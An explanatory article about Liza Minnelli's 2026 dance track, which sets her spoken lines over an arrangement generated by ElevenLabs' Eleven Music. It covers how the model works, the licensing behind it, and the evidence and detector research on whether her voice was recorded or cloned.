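# Liza Minnelli's "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" (2026): a dance track with an AI-generated arrangement

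## The song, the singer and the company

"Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" is a dance track by the American singer and actress Liza Minnelli, who was 79 when it came out on 21 January 2026. It appears on *The Eleven Album*, a compilation by the audio company ElevenLabs. The album's 13 artists worked with Eleven Music, the company's model for generating music from a written description. Minnelli speaks a few lines over music that the model generated. She maintains that the voice is her own, though early news reports disagreed about this. The song shares its title with a memoir that came out seven weeks later.

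### What is on the track

Minnelli does not sing. She repeats the title and "All eyes on you", then finishes with "All eyes on me", according to eWeek's *Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel Join Artists Co-Creating Songs With ElevenLabs AI Tech* (2026), which relied on another outlet's report for its description. She may have a few other lines, since The Star's *Liza Minnelli defends use of AI on first new song* refers only to "various phrases". Minnelli calls the lines "shout outs".

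Reports differ on the genre of the backing music. The Independent's *Liza Minnelli clarifies how much AI was used in her new song* gives the most specific label, deep house. Deep house is a mellow form of house, the club music that developed in Chicago in the 1980s with a bass drum on every beat, and it adds warm chords from soul and jazz. eWeek and Minnelli use the broader term EDM, or electronic dance music, which covers nearly any club music made with synthesizers, drum machines and computers. The Star calls it "techno", which is strictly a different and harder style. All of these labels are descriptions by ear, and only The Independent uses "deep house".

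Mashable's *An AI Liza Minnelli is the star of the 'Eleven Album'* (2026) was the least charitable review. Its reviewer had expected a show tune and got "an obnoxiously generic EDM song". The reviewer thought the producers were aiming for "Barbra Streisand", a 2010 club hit by the duo Duck Sauce, and had missed. The comparison still helps to place the track, because the only lyric in "Barbra Streisand" is Streisand's name, spoken over a loop. A dance record with a famous woman's name attached and hardly any words was already familiar.

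Understanding how the record was made requires four terms. When Minnelli's mother, Judy Garland, sings "Over the Rainbow" in the 1939 film *The Wizard of Oz*, the orchestra plays the *arrangement*, which is everything in a track except the lead voice, including the order in which the instruments enter. If an engineer had the strings in one audio file and Garland in another, each file would be a *stem*, a single layer that can be mixed on its own. Garland's singing is a *recorded voice*, the sound of a person performing, and it remains one if the engineer adds echo or cuts out a breath. A *voice clone* is a model of one person's voice, built from recordings, that can produce words the person never recorded. ElevenLabs has one of Garland, who died in 1969. In a trailer accompanying Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland*, the clone reads from L. Frank Baum's novel *The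 Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

### Minnelli's earlier recordings

Minnelli is best known for stage musicals and for *Cabaret*, the 1972 film for which she won an Oscar, but she had made a dance record before. In 1989 the English synth-pop duo Pet Shop Boys produced her album *Results* with Julian Mendelsohn. The album and its first single, a club version of Stephen Sondheim's ballad "Losing My Mind", both reached number 6 in the United Kingdom. When she announced the new track on Facebook, Minnelli called it her "first EDM single since The Pet Shop Boys era". She also described herself as "laughing like hell and losing my mind", probably a reference to the old hit. The last single from *Results* came out in February 1990, so by her count the gap was almost 36 years.

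Minnelli's latest studio album, *Confessions*, dates from 2010, but most of the press measured the gap before the new song from 2013, as Coleman (2026) did in *Liza Minnelli defends AI use on first new song in 13 years*. In April 2013 she appeared as herself in an episode of *Smash*, an NBC television drama about the making of a Broadway musical, and sang "A Love Letter from the Times", which she also recorded. The new song came out twelve years and nine months later.

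Coleman also reports that Minnelli recorded an introduction to *Act One*, a 2021 album by the singer Nicolas King. The 2026 track can still be called her "first new song in 13 years", since an introduction to somebody else's album is hardly a new Liza Minnelli song. "First new music" is harder to defend. The King introduction was presumably speech, but that is not a reason to exclude it, because Minnelli only speaks on the 2026 track too. The difference is that the introduction was for King's record and the 2026 track is her own, so "her first new song under her own name since 2013" is accurate.

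In July 2024, Minnelli told Feinstein, her friend and frequent collaborator, that she was "recording again" and producing with him and Sam Haskell. Interview magazine published the conversation as *I Made My Own Lane*. Minnelli did not say what she was recording, and nothing connects those sessions with the dance track.

### ElevenLabs and its 13 artists

ElevenLabs, which says it was founded in 2022, became known for synthetic speech, including clones of particular people's voices. It also runs the Iconic Marketplace, a catalogue of famous voices for licensing, in which Minnelli takes part. The company later moved into music with Eleven Music. A page about *The Eleven Album* (2026) on Art Garfunkel's official site presents this as a step beyond the company's established work in speech. The album showcased Eleven Music, though Mashable considered it closer to an advertisement.

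ElevenLabs' *Introducing The Eleven Album* lists an odd mixture of artists. The veterans are Minnelli, Garfunkel (of Simon & Garfunkel) and Michael Feinstein, a singer and pianist who specialises in American standards of the Gershwin era. Patrick Patrikios has written and produced for Britney Spears, Demitri Leiros composes for film and television, and Emily Falvey writes songs in Nashville. Sunsetto is a singer and producer from Nova Scotia, Iamsu! is a rapper from the San Francisco Bay Area, and KondZilla is a Brazilian funk producer with a very large YouTube audience. King Willonius is a comedian who had a viral hit with the AI-generated "BBL Drizzy". Chris Lyons is a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and also makes music. The remaining two, Kai and Angelbaby, are virtual performers whom the company bills as AI music artists.

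The artists on the album used the software in different ways. Falvey had it generate a tropical house track and then wrote a song over it. Garfunkel's piece, "Authorship", is a reading from his memoir *What Is It All But Luminous* over generated piano and the sound of rain. Consequence's *Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel Lend Their Voices to New AI Album*, citing Billboard, reported that some tracks were entirely AI-generated, sometimes with imitations of famous people's voices made with their consent, and that on others people added their own ideas and voices to generated backing. A general description of the album is therefore poor evidence of how any one track, including Minnelli's, was made.

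In January ElevenLabs had licensing partnerships with Kobalt Music and with Merlin, which represents independent labels, but none with a major label. It signed its first deal with a major in September 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). The deal is a multiyear licence with Universal Music Group for a platform on which fans will remix songs from Universal's catalogue. The platform had no name or release date at that point and will run separately from ElevenLabs' existing music generator. It will include only music by artists who choose to take part, as Tate (2026) also reported in *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs*.

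### The release, and how many tracks there are

In its press release of 21 January, ElevenLabs (2026) told listeners to find the tracks on its website or on Spotify. Mashable found many of the songs in a public Spotify playlist, but Minnelli's was at first available only on the company's site. A spokesperson promised that the rest would reach Spotify "soon". Two days later, Minnelli's side announced in a press release through EIN Presswire (2026) that the song was on "all major streaming platforms" and for sale in download stores. Consequence described the album as a Spotify exclusive, which does not match either press release or the notice on Garfunkel's site, which also lists the album on several platforms.

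The way the album was released helps explain the confusion. ElevenLabs said that the artists released their tracks through their own streaming channels, and BroadwayWorld's *Liza Minnelli Partners with ElevenLabs on New AI Music Project* (2026) repeated this. On Spotify, then, *The Eleven Album* began as a playlist of separately released singles, and someone may have counted the tracks before the playlist was complete.

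Sources disagree on how many tracks *The Eleven Album* has. McQuarrie (2026), in *Renowned Artists Collaborated on The Eleven Album by ElevenLabs*, reported eight the day after the launch. The Daily Beast's *Music Legend, 79, Ends 13-Year Hiatus With AI Song* reports 11 songs by 11 musicians, and The Star reports 13. The best figure for the January release is 13, because ElevenLabs named 13 artists and wrote that each had produced an original track. The lower figures probably reflect what was playable when the writers looked, although none of them explained the count. ElevenLabs' two announcements and the album's web page contain no track list that would settle the number.

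The figure of thirteen artists is also out of date. By June 2026 ElevenLabs' web page *Meet the Eleven Album* showed 20, with seven newcomers added to the original group, including the dance-pop performer Lei Swan and the jazz and R&B singer Skye Louise. The company's January press release had already used the phrase "landmark music series".

### A tease for a book

Minnelli called the song "a tease for my book" and invited her followers to dance while she sent the book "into the world". Grand Central Publishing released the memoir, *Kids, Wait Till You Hear This!*, on 10 March 2026, two days before her 80th birthday. She wrote it with Feinstein and the journalists Josh Getlin and Heidi Evans.

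Minnelli named the song after her memoir, according to American Songwriter's *Liza Minnelli Uses AI To Release Her First New Song*. The line she repeats over the beat had already been used to promote the book. Playbill's *Liza Minnelli Memoir Will Be Published in 2026* records that when the publisher announced the memoir, she supplied a statement about why she had finally agreed to write one and signed off with "Kids, wait 'til you hear this!"

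Her press release presented the song as a "musical extension" of the memoir that deepens its themes of authorship, resilience, humor and self-determination. According to AARP's *11 Fascinating Things We Learned From Liza Minnelli's Stunningly Candid New Memoir*, the book covers how she swapped her mother's sleeping pills for aspirin as a child, her four marriages, her relapses into addiction and her collapse on a Manhattan pavement in 2003. The press release's claim is hard to reconcile with the few words reported from the track, "All eyes on you", which mention none of this. Minnelli took the song's title, and perhaps some of its humor, from her memoir, whereas Garfunkel read a passage from his book.

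The song seems to have promoted the book, but not the other way around. The book announcement that Playbill carried promises an audio edition with unreleased autobiographical recordings, on which Minnelli and Feinstein had been working for 15 years, but doesn't mention a dance single. This is weak evidence, since the announcement came well before the song. AARP had the finished text, and its account of the contents mentions neither the song nor AI. That account lists only eleven highlights, however, so the book may still mention either in passing.

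### Credits and figures

As of early December 2026, no remix, sequel, chart placing or streaming count for the song had turned up. The streaming figures in the January publicity cover the artists' earlier careers, and they are inconsistent. ElevenLabs credited the participants with more than 5 billion streams combined in its press release, but its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, spoke of more than 1 billion in the same document. On the album's web page, the company later credited Patrikios alone with "over 5 billion".

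Neither ElevenLabs nor Minnelli named a writer, producer or engineer in the announcements, which leaves out part of how the record was made. Minnelli said her team had hired musicians and arrangers as consultants and that everyone was being paid, but she did not name them.

The closest thing to a credit for Minnelli's track is a remark by Feinstein in ElevenLabs' press release. He speaks of "our track, created with my music partner Bobby Day" and says that it sounds like a traditional dance track. Feinstein is also in the line-up, so he most likely meant a track of his own. But he could have meant Minnelli's, since he does not name the track, is her closest collaborator and shares a press agent with her. If he did mean hers, Day helped make it, and the January album may have had 12 tracks rather than 13.

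## How the music was generated and a voice added to it

No one who worked on Minnelli's track has described how they made it. ElevenLabs has documented its software, and a few of the other artists on the album have explained how they used it. That is enough to reconstruct how a record like this is made, but not the specific process used for Minnelli's.

### Eleven Music and its versions

ElevenLabs launched Eleven Music on 5 August 2025. Billboard and Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* both give that date, so any report of a December 2025 launch is wrong.

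The company's own publicity makes such mistakes easy. In its January press release, ElevenLabs called the model "newly unveiled", though the public had been using it for more than five months. The product names are also easy to confuse. In spring 2026 the company launched ElevenMusic, written as one word, an app for making, sharing and remixing songs. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform* puts the first announcement of "ElevenMusic" about eight months earlier, which is right for the model but not for the app. The app launched with *Eleven Album Vol. 2*, eight tracks for users to remix, which probably explains why the album's web page had grown from 13 artists to 20 by June.

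The version on general release in January 2026 was the first, Music v1. Music v2 came out on 26 May 2026, according to AI Musicpreneur's *ElevenLabs Music v2*. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Music v2* lists improvements including better vocals and instruments, genre changes in the middle of a song, and a better tool for regenerating one passage while leaving the rest alone. Music v2.5 followed on 11 September and is now the default in the ElevenMusic app, according to Mulliner's *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (2026). Anyone who tries the app today therefore hears a model two releases newer than the one the public had in January.

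The artists probably used Music v1 for the album too, but ElevenLabs has not said so. They were working directly with the company, which had promised a further model, Eleven Music Pro, in August. "Newly unveiled" could mean that they had early access to a newer model, or it could just be standard press-release language.

### From a description to a finished track

A user begins by describing the music in ordinary language. Most of the sample prompts in ElevenLabs' launch announcement, *Eleven Music is Here*, are about twenty words long. One is for a 1950s song with "an old crooner male vocalist" and "vinyl crackle". Another, for film-trailer music, ends with "completely instrumental".

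A record like Minnelli's needs a backing without a synthetic singer, but most prompts produce lyrics and a singer by default. ElevenLabs' *Best practices* tells users who want only a backing to add "instrumental only" to the prompt. Users can also ask for a tempo and a key. ElevenLabs promises accuracy on the tempo, but says only that the model "often" gets the key right. An invented example of a suitable prompt for a track in this style is "deep house, 124 BPM, A minor, warm electric piano chords, bass drum on every beat, instrumental only".

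The terms at launch, as Music Business Worldwide listed them, prohibited users from typing the names of artists, songwriters, publishers or labels, the titles of songs or albums, or any recognisable stretch of a song's lyrics. Mashable's reviewer thought the producers of Minnelli's track were aiming for the song "Barbra Streisand". If so, and if the ordinary terms applied to them, they could not have typed its title, which is also a singer's name, and would have had to describe the sound.

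The user then picks a length and a number of variants. According to ElevenLabs' *Music*, a user guide from mid-2026, a song can last from three seconds to five minutes, and the same prompt can produce a completely different track each time. The user therefore makes the first real decision by listening to several tracks and choosing which to keep.

The user can then edit the song in Eleven Music by rewriting the lyrics, adding, deleting, lengthening or shortening sections, and listing styles to include or exclude, either for the whole song or for a single section. The user can also type an instruction such as "Make the chorus more energetic". The audio does not change until the user presses Generate again, when the model produces a new version of the song. In a studio, by contrast, an engineer cuts up and moves an existing performance.

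Users who want more precision can replace the prompt with a composition plan, a structured list of the song's parts. In the current format, described in ElevenLabs' *Composition plans*, a plan has up to 30 parts, each lasting between three seconds and two minutes. Each part has its own text, up to 50 styles to include and up to 50 to avoid. The styles in the first part set the genre for the whole song. An earlier edition of *Composition plans* describes an older format with named sections such as "Outro", each with its own styles, lyrics and length in milliseconds. The "granular control" over lyrics, timing and instrumentation mentioned in the album's publicity is roughly this ability to set the text, length and styles of each part.

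A plan can also call for speech. One of ElevenLabs's examples is a short advertisement with a "spoken voiceover" by a "confident male voice" over background music. Eleven Music can therefore generate speech over a beat without a human speaker. A spoken line on a generated track does not prove that a person recorded it, so the evidence about Minnelli's voice has to come from other sources.

The last step is exporting the track. In mid-2026 the standard download was an MP3, a compressed format that discards some of the sound. Mulliner reported that lossless downloads were available in the ElevenMusic app by September. For the album, ElevenLabs advertised "up to six studio-quality stems" but didn't say which layers of the music these were. Software that splits music into six stems usually produces one each for vocals, drums, bass, guitar and piano, and a sixth for everything else.

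ElevenLabs told users in an earlier guide, *Prompting Eleven Music*, that the v1 model "does not generate stems directly from a full track". It suggested generating layers one at a time by putting the word "solo" before an instrument. The current guide describes a menu option that separates a finished track into stems. ElevenLabs may have added the option before January and updated the guide late, or the album's artists may have had early access to it.

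Either way, software that separates a finished mix has to estimate which part of the sound came from which instrument, and it makes small errors, such as leaving a trace of cymbal in the keyboard stem. These errors can be a nuisance in a remix, but they hardly matter on a record where someone talks over the music, because the stems all play together again and the errors largely cancel out.

### How text becomes sound

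A computer stores sound as a long list of numbers. At CD quality, each of the two stereo channels has 44,100 numbers per second, so a three-minute song contains nearly 16 million. Generating them one at a time would be very slow, and it would be hard to keep a chorus consistent with an earlier one.

Developers get around this by compressing the audio first. They train a pair of neural networks, one to shrink a recording into a much shorter sequence and the other to rebuild the sound from it. They then train a separate network, the generator, on compressed recordings paired with descriptions, until it can produce a plausible compressed sequence for a new description. Some generators build the sequence piece by piece, much as a chatbot adds one word after another. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Both methods normally involve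 chance, so one prompt can produce many different tracks. The rebuilding network then turns the sequence into audible sound.

*YuE2* (2026), an open system from the research collective M-A-P and several universities, adds a stage that is easier for a musician to follow. It takes lyrics and a description of the style and first writes a score in ABC notation. This notation represents notes and chords with ordinary letters and numbers, so a person can read the score and change the melody before the model produces any sound. YuE2 then generates the song from the score, with vocals and accompaniment. It can also skip the score and generate audio directly.

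The test results for YuE2 are indirectly relevant to Minnelli's track because they illustrate how selection helps music generators reach their top quality. YuE2 averaged 6.96 on 192 prompts, the highest of 17 systems and settings, against 6.87 for version 5 of the commercial generator Suno. M-A-P got the 6.96 with "best-of-8", meaning that the system made eight attempts at each song and kept the best. A track that somebody picked from fifty attempts involves far more human judgement than one the same model produced first time.

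It is unclear how much of this applies to Eleven Music. In its launch announcement and user guides, ElevenLabs does not give the model's architecture, size or amount of music in the training data. The composition plan looks a bit like YuE2's score, and a developer can have the software draft a plan from a prompt, then correct it before generating the music. But the plan contains words such as "steady drum beat" and "bass joins in", with no notes. Only ElevenLabs knows whether Eleven Music works out anything like a score internally.

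### Laying a voice over the backing

The Daily Beast describes the track as Minnelli's "vocal ad-libs" over an AI-generated dance arrangement. If her representative is right that the voice is her own, somebody had to combine a recording of it with the generated music. ElevenLabs' music guides cover generating music, choosing a version and exporting the stems. The remaining steps are ordinary studio work: recording the voice, aligning it with the music and mixing the two.

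The speaker normally listens to the backing on headphones, so that the microphone picks up only the voice. She records several takes, and the producer keeps the best version of each line. A singer needs the backing first, or at least its key and tempo, because the melody must fit the chords. But a producer can record a few shouted phrases before any music exists and add them later, so it is hard to tell from the finished track whether the voice or the music came first.

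Aligning means putting each phrase at the right point in the music, and it is mostly arithmetic. Nobody has published the tempo or layout of Minnelli's track, so the ones in this example are invented. At 124 beats a minute, one beat lasts 60/124 of a second, or about 0.48 seconds, and a bar of four beats lasts about 1.94 seconds. Dance music tends to change in blocks of eight or sixteen bars. If the bass enters after a 16-bar instrumental introduction, a producer who wants the title line to start with it places the line about 31 seconds in. In a composition plan, that introduction would be a section of 30,968 milliseconds.

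Small errors in tempo add up. If the model delivers 123.5 beats a minute instead of 124, the music is an eighth of a second behind the producer's grid after 16 bars, which a listener might just notice. After 64 bars, about two minutes in, it is half a second behind, slightly more than a whole beat, and every phrase placed by calculating from 124 lands in the wrong spot. A careful producer therefore measures the tempo of the exported file rather than relying on the one in the prompt.

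Mixing makes the voice and the music sound as if they belong together. The engineer evens out loud and soft words, removes low rumble and adds echo, often timed to the beat. Keyboards and speech share much of the same frequency range, so an engineer with separate stems can turn down the keyboards while Minnelli speaks and leave the drums at full strength. With a single stereo file, the engineer would have to turn down the whole backing.

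Stems also let people change the arrangement by hand. A producer can mute the drums for one bar so that "All eyes on me" stands alone, repeat a section, or replace a weak bass line. So "AI-generated arrangement" could mean an unedited file from Eleven Music or generated material that a person then cut up and rebuilt.

### What the album's other artists did

Emily Falvey gave the clearest account. She called writing over her generated house track "a familiar process in an entirely new way". In pop and dance music, a producer often sends a finished backing to a songwriter, who adds the melody and words. Falvey did the songwriter's job, but her backing came from a model instead of a producer.

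In ElevenLabs' press release, KondZilla describes experimenting with elements of Brazilian funk and turning that aesthetic into an English-language trap and R&B track. KondZilla also looks forward to making "a full Brazilian funk track" as the technology evolves, which suggests that the model could not yet produce convincing Brazilian funk, the style in which KondZilla is an authority. It is unclear who operated the model. KondZilla is both a company and a producer's name, and the entry on ElevenLabs' *Eleven Album* page describes a partner director of the company, apparently named Tico.

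Michael Feinstein, who worked with his music partner Bobby Day, said the least about method and focused on who is in charge. He said that AI "may offer infinite options" and that "Creators have to make the final choices", and he described giving the software "art direction and guidance". His remarks fit the generate-and-choose routine well, but they leave out how many options he and Day listened to and whether they changed the one they kept.

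Art Garfunkel's track is the closest in form to Minnelli's, since he also speaks over generated music. He summarized it as "My voice plus the technology".

Minnelli's own statements explain why she took part, and they leave out the procedure. For her track, nobody has disclosed:

- the prompt, or whether there was a composition plan instead
- the number of attempts, and who chose between them
- the producer, unless Feinstein's remark about "our track" with Day refers to this one
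- who mixed it, and how much they altered the generated music

Minnelli said her team hired musicians and arrangers as consultants. An arranger might have written the prompt, picked the best of a dozen versions, or rebuilt the track from its stems. The arrangement would technically be AI-generated in each case, but the amount of human work would vary greatly.

### The licences behind the model

Record companies had sued the music generators Suno and Udio over whether they had permission to use the recordings in their training data. ElevenLabs, a rival, says it trained its model wholly on licensed music. Sophia Noel, who works on the company's partnerships, said so in NBC News' *Liza Minnelli is among the artists who collaborated* when the album came out, and added that the company had not taken any music to build the system.

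The announcements don't list the training recordings, so the only support for the claim is the company's word and its public deals. Two of those deals predate the launch. SourceAudio, which licenses music for film, television and advertising, gave ElevenLabs access to millions of pre-cleared songs, according to Music Business Worldwide. Billboard names the music production and distribution platform Landr as a second supplier. Much of SourceAudio's catalogue is production music, written to be unobtrusive in the background. This might explain why Mashable found Minnelli's track generic, though a short prompt or a hasty choice could have had the same effect.

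The better-known deals are with Merlin and the music publisher Kobalt. ElevenLabs mentions both in the album's publicity, but when it signed them, they were for a later model, Eleven Music Pro. Billboard reported in August 2025 that the first version of Eleven Music was already available, and that ElevenLabs would train Pro on works by Kobalt and Merlin clients who opted in. If Minnelli's backing was made with the first version, the Kobalt and Merlin catalogues probably contributed nothing to it.

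The terms still show what a training licence looks like. Kobalt's licence is worldwide and lasts two years. At first, a song qualified only if Kobalt and Merlin's members together controlled all the rights to both the composition and the recording. Participants share a pool of royalties according to how many of their works are in the training data, so a hypothetical songwriter with 20 of 10,000 works would start with 0.2% of the pool. A formula that Billboard's source would not reveal then raises or lowers that share according to each song's popularity on other platforms.

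In an email to its songwriters, which Billboard obtained, Kobalt also promised "No identifiable soundalikes", hidden markers in the audio to monitor its use, and terms as good as any label's. It listed the expected uses as background music for brands and studios, safe music for social media posts, and "novelty songs". Minnelli's track, on which the 79-year-old Broadway star shouts over deep house, could fit the last category.

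Permission to train a model, permission to release its output, and ownership of that output are separate matters. Billboard reported that under the August 2025 terms, customers on the Free, Starter and Enterprise plans could not put generated music on streaming services. Minnelli's team announced the song on all the major services, so it must have had another plan or a separate arrangement with the company.

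ElevenLabs has since added licences, including one with the French music company Believe in April 2026. ElevenLabs now words its claim a little more loosely. White (2026) writes in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* that the app is "built with licensed music from artists, labels, and publishers", which, unlike Noel's statement, does not strictly exclude other music.

The agreement with Universal Music Group, which ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 10 September, covers the remix platform for fans and joint work on audio tools for artists and songwriters. Angelo (2026) describes such agreements as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. This one came almost eight months too late to affect Minnelli's track. It may not affect the current model either, since Mulliner notes that the agreement is separate from Music v2.5, which was released a day later.

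## Was the voice recorded or cloned? The evidence

Minnelli probably spoke the lines herself. She has said so publicly, and her representative reportedly confirmed it. But neither source is independent, and nobody seems to have published session details or an audio analysis that would let an outsider check. Listening to the track doesn't settle the question either, because a good clone of a few shouted words is very hard to tell from a real recording.

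### How a voice clone works

A voice can be cloned from a few sample recordings of the person speaking. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' Instant Voice Cloning, using only each person's first two recordings. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used the same tool with about four minutes of recordings per speaker. Minnelli's decades of films, interviews and concerts would supply far more material.

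A neural network then reduces the samples to an embedding, a list of numbers that captures what stays the same in the voice whatever the person says, such as the pitch range and the roughness of the tone. Software can compare two voices by comparing their lists, usually with cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. If the lists had only two numbers each, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, where each 5 is the length of a list drawn as an arrow. Barrington and colleagues used a program that describes each voice with 192 numbers. They paired every speaker with the closest match among the other speakers, and these pairs had an average similarity of 0.6. ElevenLabs' cloning software may describe voices differently.

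Next, the user types the words. A generator produces new speech that fits both the text and the numerical description, much as a music generator produces a song from a prompt. A user who dislikes the delivery can generate the line again.

Voice conversion is another possibility. *When voices can be cloned*, a 2026 paper about singers and generative audio, defines it as changing a speaker's timbre, or tone colour, while keeping the words. Someone else could shout "All eyes on you" with good comic timing, and software could then make the line sound like Minnelli. The paper also notes that reproducing a singer's timbre doesn't necessarily reproduce the phrasing, dynamics and timing. If the shout-outs have Minnelli's delivery as well as her tone, that slightly favours a recorded voice, but a skilled impressionist with conversion software could supply both.

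Editing is different because it starts with sound that Minnelli made. If an engineer splices words from two different days into one sentence, the result is still a recorded voice, because she spoke every syllable. The words need not come from a session for this song. A producer could in principle have taken the title line from the autobiographical recordings she made with Feinstein, and the voice would still count as recorded, though there is no sign that this happened.

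### What a listener can tell

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to 300 people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Half of the clips were real, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones.

A separate group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 11% when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. So a clone can sound like the right person even to someone who has just heard the original.

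Lavan and colleagues similarly found that clones could sound as real as human voices, in a test with 50 listeners, 40 human voices and 40 clones. To compare clean examples of each, they first removed breaths, background noise and obvious glitches from all the recordings. A producer preparing a vocal for a dance record does much the same, which makes their test more relevant to Minnelli's track. They collected their data in October 2024, and a clone made in late 2025 would probably have been better.

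Practice may not help listeners much in identifying AI-generated speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to this speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

All these listeners heard speech without music, whereas Minnelli's listeners hear a few short phrases over a bass drum. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately than shorter ones, and unscripted speech more accurately than scripted sentences. A listener has many chances to notice an odd stress or a misplaced breath in a long, rambling anecdote, but almost none in "All eyes on you", where the beat may also cover them. Echo makes judging harder still, because it blurs the ends of words and makes even a real voice sound artificial.

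Fans have one advantage over the people in these experiments, who judged strangers' voices. They know Minnelli's voice and may know how it has changed with age. A clone built from 1970s recordings would probably sound too young for a woman of 79. But ElevenLabs could have used recent samples, so a voice that sounds the right age could be either recorded or cloned.

### Minnelli's post and her representative

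On 21 January 2026, the day the song came out, Minnelli denied on Facebook that the voice was a clone. Coleman, writing for Entertainment Weekly the next day, dated the post to Wednesday, which was the 21st, and DNA Magazine's *The Internet Asked If Liza Minnelli’s New EDM Track Was A Deepfake* gives the same date. The Independent dates it to Thursday. In the post, she refers to the single's release as "today", which supports the 21st, and a post from Wednesday evening in New York would have appeared on Thursday in London.

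Yardbarker carried the fullest text of Minnelli's statement, in a story from the news agency BANG Showbiz. She approves of the actor Matthew McConaughey's early investment in ElevenLabs, but says she will not allow the company to "Create, clone or copy my voice!" On this track, she writes, "we used AI arrangements. Not AI vocals," and she insists, "The shout outs are all mine!" She also complains that "a few trolls" had neither read "the truth" nor checked with her or her partners.

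The important phrase is "Not AI vocals", which rules out a clone and, on any natural reading, a converted voice too. "The shout outs are all mine" could, at a stretch, describe a clone that she owned or had approved. The line about never letting the company copy her voice is less useful. The A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight* reported that Minnelli had already agreed to license a clone through the Iconic Marketplace, so her line can be true only of this track.

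Minnelli is also unlikely to be wrong about whether she recorded herself shouting the title of her own book, even if she could be wrong about which software made a drum loop. If the post is false, she or whoever runs her account is lying, or she approved a text she hadn't read closely. She had a motive to deny using a clone, since the criticism had already started and she had a memoir to sell. But a false denial would have been risky, because people at ElevenLabs and on her own team would have known the truth.

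She probably didn't invent the account in response to the criticism either, because on the day of the release BroadwayWorld was already describing "authentic vocals" with artificially generated arrangements. That description may well be the "truth" the trolls had failed to read.

The representative's confirmation is limited evidence. eWeek wrote on 22 January that the voice was Minnelli's own and not an AI re-creation, according to her representative, but it was repeating a report from an outlet it did not name, probably Variety. eWeek gives neither the representative's name nor the exact words. Even a direct quotation would not be independent evidence, because a representative normally learns such things from the client or her team. The confirmation does make it less likely that the Facebook post was a slip or a careless choice of words.

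### What the company left out

ElevenLabs' January press release doesn't explain how Minnelli's vocals were made. Her statement in it mentions "using my voice and new tools", which fits a recorded voice or a licensed clone equally well. The company's blog announcement says that artists used the model "in different ways" but doesn't describe how each artist used it.

The omission left room for reasonable doubt. Some of the album's tracks reportedly use AI soundalikes of consenting celebrities, and Consequence wrote that it was unclear whether Minnelli's and Garfunkel's contributions would be human, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated. Mashable found it unclear how much Minnelli had to do with producing the track. Coleman asked ElevenLabs and a representative for Minnelli and did not immediately hear back from either. The lack of a quick reply proves little, since the article appeared the day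 after the release and publicists are often slow, but it meant Entertainment Weekly had only the post to rely on.

ElevenLabs' silence may be slight evidence that the voice was recorded. The company sells voice clones, and its press release devotes a whole section to the Iconic Marketplace, which it presents as an opportunity "beyond" the artists' contributions to the album. A licensed clone of the album's most famous performer would have been an excellent demonstration of the product, and the company would have had every reason to mention it. Fear of a backlash could have kept the company quiet, but it was openly promoting clones of other stars at the time.

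Practical considerations also suggest that the voice was recorded. Saying a handful of phrases takes a few minutes, and a phone could record them well enough for a dance track. Cloning would save almost no work here, although it saves a great deal on a 12-hour audiobook.

### Session files and the watermark

The best evidence would be the session files, meaning the original microphone audio and the project in which the producer assembled the track. A real session normally leaves signs such as false starts, rejected takes, coughs, talking between lines, or backing music leaking from the headphones. The files would also carry dates. Someone could fake all this, but it would take far more effort than recording the lines. Minnelli's team could settle most of the dispute by releasing ten seconds of an unused take.

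Checking for a watermark would be quicker. Sophia Noel of ElevenLabs told NBC News that each AI-cloned voice includes a "sonic fingerprint", a unique sound frequency that identifies it as the company's work. Finding this watermark in Minnelli's vocal would be strong evidence of a clone, but not finding it would be weaker evidence that she recorded the vocal, because mixing and compression might have damaged the signal, or someone might have made the clone with another company's software.

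ElevenLabs' software also generated the backing, and Kobalt told its songwriters that generated music would carry its own hidden markers. If Eleven Music already added these markers in January, a check of the finished song could come back positive because of the backing, even if Minnelli recorded the vocal. Testing the voice alone would require the vocal stem from before the mix, which ElevenLabs or Minnelli's producer would have to supply.

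### Detectors on a mixed track

Outsiders have only the finished song, so they would need a detector that works on a voice mixed with music. Most detectors of AI-generated music look for small, regular peaks in the frequency spectrum, which are left by the network that turns compressed data back into sound. The peaks are always in the same places for a given network design. These detectors can be more than 99% accurate on tracks that are wholly human or wholly generated, but Minnelli's track, if her account is right, is a mix of the two.

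Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at the streaming service Deezer tested this combination of a real voice and a generated backing in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026). They took 150 songs with separate vocal and accompaniment files and ran copies of those files through a neural audio compressor, which leaves the same kind of trace as a music generator. They mixed four versions of each song: all real, all "generated", and the two hybrids. They mixed each version at five loudness settings, making 3,000 mixes in total.

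An ordinary detector could not tell the hybrids apart. Depending on the loudness setting, it labelled 97% to 100% of the tracks with a real voice over a generated backing as fully AI-generated. Such a detector would therefore almost certainly label Minnelli's song "AI", which would show only that the music is generated, as she had already said.

A detector can still mistake a real voice for a fake one after software separates it from generated music. When Rigaud and colleagues tested this with the voice and backing at their original balance, the detector wrongly flagged 94.7% of the real voices that came from a mix with generated music, because the separation software had left traces of the backing in the vocal file. This is the test a fan with free software would be most likely to run on Minnelli's track, and it would probably flag her voice as fake even if she had recorded every word.

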